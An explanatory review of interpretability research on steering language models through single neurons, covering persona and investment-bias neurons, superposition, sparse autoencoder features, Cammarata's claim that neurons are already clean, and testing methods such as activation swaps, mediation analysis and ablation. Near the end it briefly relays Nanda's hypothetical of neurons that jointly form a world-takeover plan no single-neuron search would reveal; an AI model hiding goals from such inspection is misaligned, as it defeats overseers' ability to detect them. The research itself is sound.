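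The evidence that the neuron works in both directions is weaker than the schedule suggests. The negative push returned the ratings to their normal level but barely below it. Since the character is eager without intervention, the scale leaves little room to measure added warmth. A prompt that describes a cold character would better test whether the neuron can add warmth.

#### What else changed

When asked "what is 9 times 6", the character sometimes replied "Who cares about math". The unmodified model answered correctly in all three trials, and the model with random neurons pushed did so in eight of nine. With neuron 7515 pushed, the model gave the answer in one of three trials at a dose of 0.3 and in two of three at 0.4. Every number it gave was right, so the push seems to have made the character evasive without damaging its arithmetic.

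These evasions could be an unwanted side effect or a sign that the neuron really changes the character's attitude, since a person keeping their distance might also dodge a question about multiplication. Either way, they are included in the main result, and two evasive replies out of 27 could raise the average distance by as much as 0.3 points.

Average coherence fell from about 4.9 out of 5 to between 4.2 and 4.6. The replies generally became more distant up to a dose of 0.4, but at 0.5 they became vaguer instead of colder. Pushing a random neuron to −0.5 made the text collapse. That is less than a third of the average relative dose at which Liu found that random neurons break this model's text. The two studies define collapse differently, which may explain part of the gap, or this neuron may have been unusually disruptive.

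Without the character prompt, the neuron had a much smaller effect. On six ordinary assistant tasks, a dose of 0.3 lowered rated warmth from 3.28 to 3.06 and a dose of 0.5 lowered it to 2.78, while the quality of the work hardly changed. The neuron therefore makes replies more distant mainly when the prompt allows for it, and even then some replies are unaffected. At a dose of 0.3, the character still greeted news of a new job with "OMG that's insane".

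Chawla and Dhiman describe their choice of neuron and dose as exploratory. They did not compare the intervention with prompting the model to play a distant character, so it is unclear whether changing the neuron achieves anything that a written instruction couldn't do better.

### Advice to buy or sell

Park and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on a narrower kind of stance, a model's general tendency to recommend buying or selling shares. They gave five open models equal numbers of made-up positive and negative reports about each of 427 companies, in random order, and made them choose between "buy" and "sell". They then computed a bias score:

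π = (N_buy − N_sell) / (N_buy + N_sell)

A score of 1 means the model always outputs "buy", −1 means it always outputs "sell", and 0 means it outputs both equally often. Since the evidence is balanced, a score far from 0 reflects a bias in the model.

To find a neuron for adjusting this leaning, they computed the gradient of the difference between the "buy" and "sell" logits with respect to every MLP neuron and averaged it over the companies. Averaging before taking the size favours neurons that push the decision the same way for every company. They then split the companies into two groups. For each remaining neuron, they used one group to work out which change in activation should give each target score, and the other to check whether it did. They kept the neuron with the smallest error.

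In all five models, the score rose or fell steadily as Park and colleagues changed the chosen neuron's activation. They could move four of the models nearly all the way from always selling to always buying. The table shows the results when they set the neuron to make the model neutral.

| Model | Layer of the neuron | Score before | Score after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 of 36 | +0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
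| Llama-4-Scout | 26 of 48 | +0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 31 of 48 | +0.095 | +0.010 | 21.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 24 of 48 | 0.000 | 0.000 | None |
| Mistral-24B | 28 of 40 | −0.029 | −0.029 | None |

Two of the five models, those from Google and Mistral, had no measurable overall leaning toward buying or selling, so the neutral setting didn't change them. This doesn't fit the investment commentator Klement's conclusion from the experiment, in *It's not you, it's your AI*, that every language model has biases. The two models may still have other biases, such as a preference for certain industries.

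The last column shows that the share of "buy" decisions in Qwen3-8B fell by about 29 percentage points, almost exactly the share of decisions that changed. Nearly all the changes therefore went from buy to sell, as expected if the neuron shifts one underlying tendency. In DeepSeek-R1-14B, the share of "buy" fell by only about 4 points although 21% of decisions changed. Roughly 13% must have gone from buy to sell and 8% from sell to buy, so most of the changes in this model cancelled out and left only a small net shift toward neutrality.

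#### A leaning or a word

The simplest explanation for these results is that the neuron raises the score of the word "sell" relative to "buy". Neurons are selected for this effect, so the chosen neuron is almost guaranteed to control the one-word decision.

Park and colleagues checked that the adjusted models still respond to evidence. They varied the mix of reports from four negative ones to four positive ones, called the balance x, and fitted the curve

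π(x) = tanh(k(x − δ))

where δ is the balance at which the model is neutral and k is how strongly it responds to the evidence. In Qwen3-8B, the adjustment moved δ from −0.346 to +0.019 while k changed only from 1.81 to 1.98. The model no longer needed mostly negative evidence before it would sell, and it remained at least as sensitive to the evidence as before.

That rules out a crude failure in which the model says "sell" regardless of what it has read. But it doesn't separate a change of outlook from a push on one word. On this curve, the log-odds of "buy" are 2k(x − δ). Adding a constant c to them gives

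2k(x − δ) + c = 2k(x − (δ − c/2k))

which is the same curve with the same k and a shifted δ. A neuron that merely added about 1.4 to the log-odds of "sell" in every prompt would produce nearly the pattern observed in Qwen3-8B.

The written reasons may not be better evidence, because the required answer format puts the decision before the reason. For Boeing, the unmodified Qwen3-8B recommended buying and stressed a defence contract. Given the same reports with the neuron adjusted, it recommended selling and stressed weak cash flow. But even an unmodified model would probably justify selling once "sell" was in its answer. One could test this by writing "sell" into the unmodified model's answer and comparing its reasons with those of the adjusted model.

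DeepSeek-R1-14B avoids this problem because it reasons at length before it decides. In an example about Exxon Mobil, its reasoning with and without the push was identical for the first 831 characters, and then the model weighed the same evidence differently. However, any small disturbance can change the course of a long chain of reasoning, and this is the model in which many decisions changed in the wrong direction.

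#### Searching for bad news

The results of a third test, with Qwen3-8B, are harder to attribute to the words "buy" and "sell". Park and colleagues used the model as an agent to research 417 companies. For each company, the model started with only the name and a reporting period, and wrote four search queries. A keyword search then found passages in a transcript of the company's latest earnings call. The model saw short previews of ten passages, chose four to read in full, and wrote a memo with a decision.

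The neuron was set to make the agent's final decisions neutral, because the agent otherwise leaned heavily toward buying. Compared with the unmodified agent, emphasis on bad news rose by 88% in the search queries, by 41% in the passages it opened and by 74% in the memos.

The agent wrote its queries before it had read any evidence or made any decision, so they weren't justifying an earlier verdict. This is the best evidence in the study that the neuron affects more than one word. The neuron could still be promoting a wider set of words, such as "risk" and "decline", wherever they fit. The memo and the choice of passages also depend partly on the earlier queries, because an agent that searches for problems will find more of them. Pushing the neuron only while the model writes its queries, or only while it writes the memo, would separate these effects. The percentages are relative, so a rise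 of 88% could mean an increase from 10% of queries to 19% or from 40% to 75%.

Another test compared pushing the neuron with instructing the model to be pessimistic. With a prompt of about 550 tokens, the two methods made Qwen3-8B equally bearish. Park and colleagues then added transcripts about unrelated companies until the prompt reached about 16,000 tokens. The instruction gradually lost its effect, but the push on the neuron did not. This is a practical advantage, though it follows from how each method works. The experimenters pushed the neuron at every token, while the instruction appeared only once, at the start, so each added transcript moved it further from the request. Repeating the instruction near the end would have made the comparison fairer.

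Prompts also did badly at removing the models' existing bias. Telling Mistral-24B that it had no strong leaning made it recommend buying every time. Telling Llama-4-Scout that it favoured buying made it favour selling. The neuron gave the score closest to zero in four of the five models, but in two of those this was because its neutral setting changed nothing. The comparison also favours the neuron because the experimenters tuned its activation to reach a score of zero but did not tune the prompts' wording in the same way.

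In a last exploratory test, Qwen3-8B ranked shares each week from general market and industry headlines, and the 100 highest-ranked formed a portfolio. Adjusting the neuron changed the rankings and therefore the portfolio, even though the model saw no news about individual companies. At the strongest settings, the portfolio's return relative to its volatility beat that of 95% of randomly formed portfolios. This isn't evidence of better advice, because the test covered only 28 weeks of returns and left out trading costs.

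#### Other neurons and other abilities

In Qwen3-8B, three neurons in layers near the chosen one could also move the score over its entire range. The next-best neuron's error was 0.048, compared with 0.038 for the chosen one. All of them had passed the gradient screen, so this doesn't mean that any neuron would work. Park and colleagues report no test of random neurons at matched doses, so it is unclear how much of the effect on search queries and memos is specific to the neurons they selected.

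The paper compares the neuron with two established methods that add a vector to the residual stream. All three could move every model's score steadily through zero. The single neuron covered less of the range than either alternative in DeepSeek-R1-14B, but in Llama-4-Scout it covered more of the range than one of the alternatives did. The paper presents the neuron's main advantage as a smaller intervention, which changes one number per token instead of thousands. But as the paper acknowledges, changing one neuron also adds a whole vector to the residual stream. The difference therefore lies mostly in how the experimenter chooses the vector.

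Damage to other abilities was small. None of the 105 comparisons (seven benchmarks, three settings and five models) showed a significant loss after correction for the number of tests, while the two other methods had four and two. Fourteen of the comparisons couldn't have shown a loss because they compared the already neutral models from Google and Mistral with themselves.

The largest change was a gain of 4.04 percentage points in Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, when the model was set to lean toward selling. The gain was 2.57 points at the neutral setting and 1.59 points at a setting that still favoured buying, though less than the unmodified model did. Llama-4-Scout's gains were smaller but also grew as the model was pushed further toward selling. In these two models, the neuron may therefore represent something broader than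 a view on shares, such as a general wariness of positive claims. Gemma-4-12B showed the opposite pattern, so its neuron may do something else.

Park and colleagues also report these benchmarks only for settings calibrated on the buy-or-sell task, which leaves out the larger changes behind the most impressive results. For Qwen3-8B, the neutral setting in that task changed the neuron's activation by −11.44. The research agent needed a change of −34.42 and the long prompts −42.34, about three and four times as much. The effect of these larger changes on the model's arithmetic or reading comprehension is therefore unknown.

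## Whether the neuron is the right unit of control

The neuron that made Qwen3-8B more likely to sell shares also raised its score on a test of popular misconceptions. Side effects like this may be unavoidable if a neuron rarely corresponds to a single property. Many researchers concluded years ago that this was the case and turned to directions that combine many neurons. In October 2026, one of the researchers behind that conclusion argued that it was wrong.

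### More concepts than neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern of activation over several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

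Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", while 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If "dog" and "heart" are active at once, the network may treat the combination as "apple".

A slightly different version of this example shows why superposition is bad news for anyone who wants to control one concept with one neuron. Suppose the five concepts are directions in the plane of the two neurons, spaced 72 degrees apart, and the first lies along neuron A. Later layers measure concept k by the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction. Raising neuron A by δ then changes the measurement by

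δ cos(72° × (k − 1))

The change is δ for the first concept, 0.31δ for the second and fifth, and −0.81δ for the third and fourth, so an experimenter who wanted to change only the first concept has changed all five.

In a larger layer, an experimenter can change one concept with less effect on the others, but only by pushing along that concept's direction. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If concepts lie along such directions, a push of length 1 along one concept's direction changes that concept by 1 and each of the others by about 0.01. The same push on a single neuron changes every concept, including the intended one, by about 0.01.

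Pushing one neuron switched Qwen3-4B's output to Chinese, while pushing ten random neurons in the same layer equally hard did not. At least some properties must therefore be more concentrated than an extreme version of superposition allows, in which every concept is spread across so many neurons that no single one can control anything specific.

### Steering along a learned direction

If concepts are directions, an experimenter can try to find those directions and push along them. Researchers found the sentiment direction in GPT-2 by comparing positive and negative words, which requires choosing the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a second network, trained separately, that takes an activation vector x from the language model and rebuilds it from a small number of learned directions d_j:

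f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Σ_j f_j d_j + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j f_j

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the numbers f_j at zero. Researchers usually use many more directions than x has coordinates, so that each concept can have its own direction. They call each f_j, together with its direction, a feature.

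Steering with a feature adds a multiple of d_j to the model's activations. When those activations are the residual stream, this is the same operation as pushing a neuron, with d_j in place of the neuron's write direction v. Training the language model produces v, while training the autoencoder to describe that model produces d_j.

Anthropic gave the most famous demonstration in May 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) explains that the company added the feature's vector to the internal representation of every word in its Claude chatbot and let the public use the result for 24 hours. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the chatbot brought up the bridge no matter how irrelevant it was, until Anthropic reversed the change.

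Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clearly enough to introduce the topic across unrelated questions, which most of the persona neurons have not been shown to do. But the effect was far from specific, and bringing up the bridge in response to a recipe request makes the answer worse. The demonstration does not show whether a weaker intervention would have limited these mentions to relevant answers.

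AxBench, the benchmark on which Ernst and colleagues tested groups of units, penalises this kind of failure. When Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced it in 2025, they found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model, with fine-tuning second. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than even simple baselines.

Features have also turned out to be less clear-cut than they first appeared, and they have drawn much the same complaints that researchers had made about neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" could activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

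Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. Arora and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the two as practical tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons in open models using the passages that most activated each neuron, automatic descriptions of it, and a translation of its output vector into words. Steering with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods and required no further training or labelled examples.

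That result removes one reason for preferring learned directions, but the standard for control is modest, because prompting beat the trained methods in the original AxBench comparison. Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though generally better than a keyword search.

### Models trained to have meaningful units

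Researchers can train a model whose individual units are more likely to be meaningful, instead of looking for meaningful directions in a finished model. In an early example, *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned small transformers so that the hidden state at each layer had to be a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, called a codebook. They then looked for entries that the model used when a topic was present, and switched on those entries during generation to produce text about that topic. An entry is either selected or not, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose how strongly to activate it, and the model never receives a vector longer than those it was trained on.

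*TopK Language Models* (2025) builds a similar restriction into an otherwise ordinary transformer. At chosen layers, the model keeps only the k largest coordinates of its hidden state:

TopK(x)_i = x_i if x_i is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise

Rotating the coordinates of an ordinary residual stream need not change what the model does, but in these models it would change which coordinates are kept. Training can therefore favour coordinates that are individually meaningful, much as the gates in the 2017 network may have favoured a single sentiment unit. Intervening on a single unit in these models can steer the topic of the text.

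Such models show that one unit can represent a topic when an architectural rule encourages it. They are weak evidence about Qwen or Llama, which have no such rule.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that ordinary models need no such restriction. He had co-written the 2020 work that presented individual neurons as building blocks of vision models and helped make the case for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says that he and others misread the evidence.

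Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that look polysemantic start out detecting one thing and then branch into related things during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated.

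The two theories predict different side effects. Pushing a neuron that combines unrelated concepts should introduce unrelated material, while pushing one that has branched into neighbouring concepts should introduce material related to its main concept. In the second case, pushing the "do it yourself" neuron might add home repairs and occasional words spelt with "iy", but not French cooking. Side effects should also be broader in smaller networks, because Cammarata finds that a smaller network uses one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one has a neuron for each. One could test the two theories by pushing a random sample of neurons by a moderate amount and asking raters who don't know the neurons' labels whether the changes in the text are related.

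#### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. Roughly another 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range, so a neuron with one effect at the positive end and an unrelated effect at the negative end would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean, independently of each other, about 81% of neurons (0.9²) would be clean at both ends, and some of those would still have two unrelated effects. This matters for control, which has to work in both directions. A neuron whose positive end produces guarded replies can also be used to make replies eager only if its negative end produces eagerness.

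The estimate also depends on how weak an activation the auditors count. Cammarata explains in a footnote that including weaker activations tends to add related meanings. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. When he looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% did not seem to be arbitrary mixtures, though he warns that these samples were small.

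Much of the excitement came from comparing the 90% with a figure from 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures aren't directly comparable, as the newsletter thezvi points out, because the earlier one is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata has re-examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The choice of model therefore seems to explain only about 20 points of the difference, while the rest comes from better tools, looser criteria, or both.

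#### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a Hyperdimensional essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. However, an inventive observer can find something in common among almost any six objects, so a unifying description is worth little if it only fits examples the observer has already seen.

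A single description of what a neuron responds to is more useful if it also predicts new cases. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words as well, so the description had correctly predicted the content of strings that looked like noise.

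In October, readers had to judge the language-model audit largely without a description of its methods, because Goodfire had not yet published the promised technical paper. OpenAI staff were among the essay's most vocal admirers, but their praise is not independent confirmation, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* later reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

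#### The companion paper

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, which raised its prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. A different set of neurons is weak on each pass, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. Most of a neuron's influence comes when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

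Researchers can concentrate on a small part of each neuron's range, which is encouraging for interpretation. Experiments that clamp or push a neuron at every token are more of a problem. They make a neuron that normally matters on a few percent of tokens strongly active on all of them, so later layers receive a combination of signals they would seldom receive otherwise.

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This answers part of Nanda's objection, because the groups depend on connections inside the network rather than only on whether a person finds the texts similar. But the summary claims this for "the majority" of neurons, which is weaker than 90% of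 poles, and the paper concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In the range where the neuron is strongly active, activations simulated from the description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.
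- Agents used the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because a random passage is rarely about anything close to the neuron's subject. The written texts are more convincing because a vague description would help little in beating 10 billion tokens.

Other methods split neurons more finely. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions, then groups these by meaning. Before a final refinement step, it found an average of about five groups per neuron in one early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron, for example, could have a group about causation and another about prepositions. Methods that separate meanings tend to find more of them than methods that look for a main function, so the two results may describe the same neurons.

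### What activates a neuron and what it writes

Much of this dispute is about which inputs activate a neuron. When an experimenter sets the activation directly, the result depends on the neuron's write direction and on how later layers respond to it. A neuron can therefore appear to respond to unrelated inputs and still have a simple effect on the output.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It adds the word "John" on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name, so somebody searching a catalogue for "John" would miss it. The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so raising its activation would probably make the name less likely.

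This neuron has a clean output, but that output is only a word. The hacker's tool and the evangelist share only a name, so increasing the neuron's activation would presumably make that name more likely without determining which of them the text is about. Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, a neuron's single meaning can be just one token.

In a wider sample of outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of cases. This makes unrelated side effects less likely than superposition would suggest, at least while the neuron stays near its ordinary range. It is weaker evidence about the effects of pushing with a vector as long as the residual stream itself.

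Unlike pushing a neuron's activation, ablating the neuron removes whatever it contributes in every context where it is active. Ablating neuron 2760 could therefore disturb answers about both cybersecurity and the Bible. This makes the range of inputs that activate a neuron a better guide to the side effects of ablating it than to those of pushing it.

#### Readable neurons with little effect

A neuron can have a sensible meaning and still have little effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. This fits the results for entity neurons, since very few neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could bring up a person or place on their own.

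Suppose 20 neurons each supply a twentieth of the signal for "Paris", and all write in the same direction. Zeroing one removes 5% of the signal, which will rarely change an answer. Raising one to 20 times its usual activation would make it supply as much signal as all 20 normally do, if the text stays coherent under so large a change. The same readable neuron would therefore look irrelevant in an ablation experiment but powerful in a steering experiment.

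#### Effective neurons without a tidy label

Park and colleagues selected a neuron with no label for its effect on investment advice, and its wider influence suggests that neither "buy" nor "sell" fully describes it. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory LessWrong post, also selects neurons by their effect on a decision and finds that changing about five in a late layer can sometimes reverse it. It suggests that this method is a crude substitute for learning a sparse set of features. But neurons in late layers are close to the output, so they may reverse the decision by changing the score of one word.

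Cammarata has moved away from describing neurons by nouns. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares them to control flow in a computer program and emphasizes "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". On this view, pushing a neuron should have an effect only when it has something to let through. The neuron that made a chat character distant behaved roughly this way, since pushing it had a much smaller effect when the prompt contained no character. A fixed label such as "coldness" would therefore describe that neuron well only in some settings.

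Neurons may also do things together that none of them does alone. In a deliberately absurd example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan, and neither would a search that pushes one neuron at a time, such as the persona search published in the *Neuron Persona Library*. Searching pairs would take far more tests, because the model in that search has about 98 billion pairs of neurons.

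## How to test whether a unit controls content or only tracks words

Even a correct label for a neuron doesn't establish how changing the neuron's activation will affect the text. Most experiments so far include some of the checks needed to find out, but few if any include all of them. A full test takes one candidate unit through a series of steps, each of which rules out a different mistake. The example here is sentiment, but the same steps apply to a language or a persona.

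### Select the unit on one dataset and test it on another

In a search through hundreds of thousands of units, some unit will always score highest, partly because of chance features of the texts used in the search. Experimenters should therefore decide which unit to change, in which direction and over what range before they look at the test texts. The test texts should also differ from the search texts in subject and style. If a unit found with film reviews also works on hotel reviews, it is less likely to depend on the vocabulary of film critics.

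Held-out texts don't help if the selection score measures the wrong thing. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish information that a unit encodes from information that the model uses. They ranked the 768 coordinates of a word's vector in a multilingual version of BERT by their relevance to grammatical properties such as tense and gender. Two of their rankings came from trained classifiers. The third needed no classifier and gave unit i the score

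r_i = Σ |q_i(z) − q_i(z′)|

where q_i(z) is the unit's average activation on words with label z, and the sum runs over pairs of labels.

One of the classifiers, which assumes that activations follow a bell curve, predicted the properties especially well from small sets of units, but the units it picked were poor targets for intervention. For English tense in an early layer, changing 150 of them put the same verb in another tense in 26% of predictions. Changing 30 units picked by the simple ranking by averages did so in 38%.

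Accuracy was not a reliable measure of the rankings, because this classifier sometimes did better with randomly ranked units than the other classifier did with the units it ranked highest. A classifier can also memorise which words carry which label. To detect this, Sajjad and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the experimenter gives each word a random label and retrains the classifier. If it still does well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the units.

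### Check that the unit passes on a difference between texts

If a unit carries a property, copying its activation from one text into another should transfer that property. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The experimenter then replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now continue with 2001.

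In symbols, let b be the text that the model processes, s the text that supplies the activation, and z the value of neuron a on s. The description passes if

τ(M with a ← z, run on b) = τ(M run on s)

where M is the model and τ picks out the relevant part of its output. This is much stricter than asking whether the output changes. An answer of 1987 would count as a failure, although the intervention clearly did something.

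Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions tied them to a concept, then swapped the activations of the top-ranked neurons, varying the share from 1% to 100%. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the best-correlated 20% accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, but that 20% still included hundreds of neurons, and they found no task in which a single neuron was enough.

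Inaccurate descriptions of the neurons were part of the problem. In a sample of 300 neurons from the best-scoring 0.6%, neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the strings that activated them fitted. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday". A search that relies on such descriptions will often start with the wrong neuron. Also, the search that found no single effective neuron tested ordinary activations in an older model. The neurons later found to make a model mention a particular person often needed activations far outside their normal range.

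#### Direct and indirect effects

Swapping activations can also show how much of a prompt change's effect on the output passes through a unit. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed this method from medical statistics in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator. In a language model, changing the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and the possible mediator is a unit.

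Their outcome for a prompt u is the ratio y(u) = p(he) / p(she). After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, and y was 13.1. Write y_0 for the outcome with the original word and y_x for the outcome after the change from "nurse" to "man". Let z_0 and z_x be the unit's activations on the two versions. The three effects, averaged over prompts, are

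Total = E[y_x / y_0 − 1]

Direct = E[y_(x, z_0) / y_0 − 1]

Indirect = E[y_(0, z_x) / y_0 − 1]

The experimenter measures the direct effect by changing the word while holding the unit at its original value. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the original word but set the unit to the value it would have had if the word had changed. In the nurse example, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

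A steering experiment shows what happens when somebody changes a unit's activation. It does not measure the unit's indirect effect or show whether the unit varies with the property in real text. A unit with a large steering effect and no indirect effect would be useful for controlling sentiment, but the model would not be using it to carry sentiment.

Vig and colleagues also show why testing units one at a time can mislead. In the smallest GPT-2, the units' indirect effects added up to 4.0 when they changed each unit separately, but changing all the units together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that the units reinforce one another. Part of the gap may instead come from measuring the outcome as a ratio. If 100 units each multiplied the ratio by 1.048, their separate effects of 0.048 would add up to 4.8. Together they would multiply it by 1.048^100, an effect of about 108, even though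 their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. Vig and colleagues report that their results held with other measures, so this arithmetic may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a unit with a negligible effect on its own may still belong to a group with a large effect.

### Push in both directions and compare with many random units

Several doses in each direction help to separate control from general disturbance. Let Y(t) be the average sentiment of the text at dose t, measured relative to the residual stream. The effect splits into two parts:

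Reversing part = (Y(t) − Y(−t)) / 2

Shared part = (Y(t) + Y(−t)) / 2 − Y(0)

If a unit controls content, pushing its activation up and down should shift the content in opposite directions, and this reversing part of the effect should be large and grow with the strength of the push. Damage to the text tends to appear in the part of the effect shared by both pushes, because disrupted text often drifts the same way whichever direction the unit is pushed. The prompts must leave room for the content score to move both up and down, or the limits of the scale will also create a shared part.

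The size of the shift applied to a unit needs to be chosen on data separate from the final test. Antverg and Belinkov shifted each selected unit by a multiple of the difference between its average values for two labels. They tried maximum multiples from 1 to 12 on a development set. Small multiples rarely changed the grammatical property, while large ones changed it more often but also caused more unrelated errors. They chose 8 before running the final test.

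Random units show how much change to expect from any push of the same size. They should come from the same layer as the target. For a clamp or an ablation, they should also match the target's typical contribution |a|·‖v‖, since a unit that normally writes a long vector will do more damage when somebody removes it. If N random units take part and k of them have at least as large an effect as the target, the chance of the target ranking so high by luck is

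p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

Even if the target unit beats every random unit, the p-value cannot fall below 0.09 with ten random units, but it can reach 0.01 with 99. A handful of random units can also easily miss an effect that thousands of units share, as the persona searches showed.

But a unit can affect the output more than any number of random units do without carrying the property. Yavuz's capital-city neurons passed the random-unit check, yet their activations turned out to be almost constant. Yavuz recommends adding a content-matched control. To test for sentiment, the experimenter would replace the unit's activation during a favourable review with its value from another favourable review, then with its value from a hostile one. If the unit carries sentiment, only the second replacement should change the verdict.

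### Ablate as well as push

If pushing a unit's activation up or down changes the sentiment of the generated text, this suggests that the unit is sufficient to change sentiment. Ablating the unit tests whether it is necessary, but the rest of the network may compensate.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of each layer's effect in a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They first multiplied the layer's output by the output matrix to find how much it added directly to the logit of the most probable word. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, even though the replacement could also disrupt later layers and so should have lowered it by at least that much.

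In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and the attention heads of layer 20 then contributed more to the same word. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most probable word, also lowered it less. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so it had never had to work with parts missing. On average, the compensation was only partial. The study covered whole layers, and single neurons may behave differently.

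*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation for some of these cases. Suppose a component adds 3 to a word's logit, and a later component that responds to it subtracts 2. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 1. The later component was already opposing the first in the intact model, so nothing took over after the ablation, even though two-thirds of the loss appears to have been replaced. On a task in which GPT-2 must pick the right name to finish a sentence, the seven attention heads that fitted the paper's dose law all opposed earlier components in this way.

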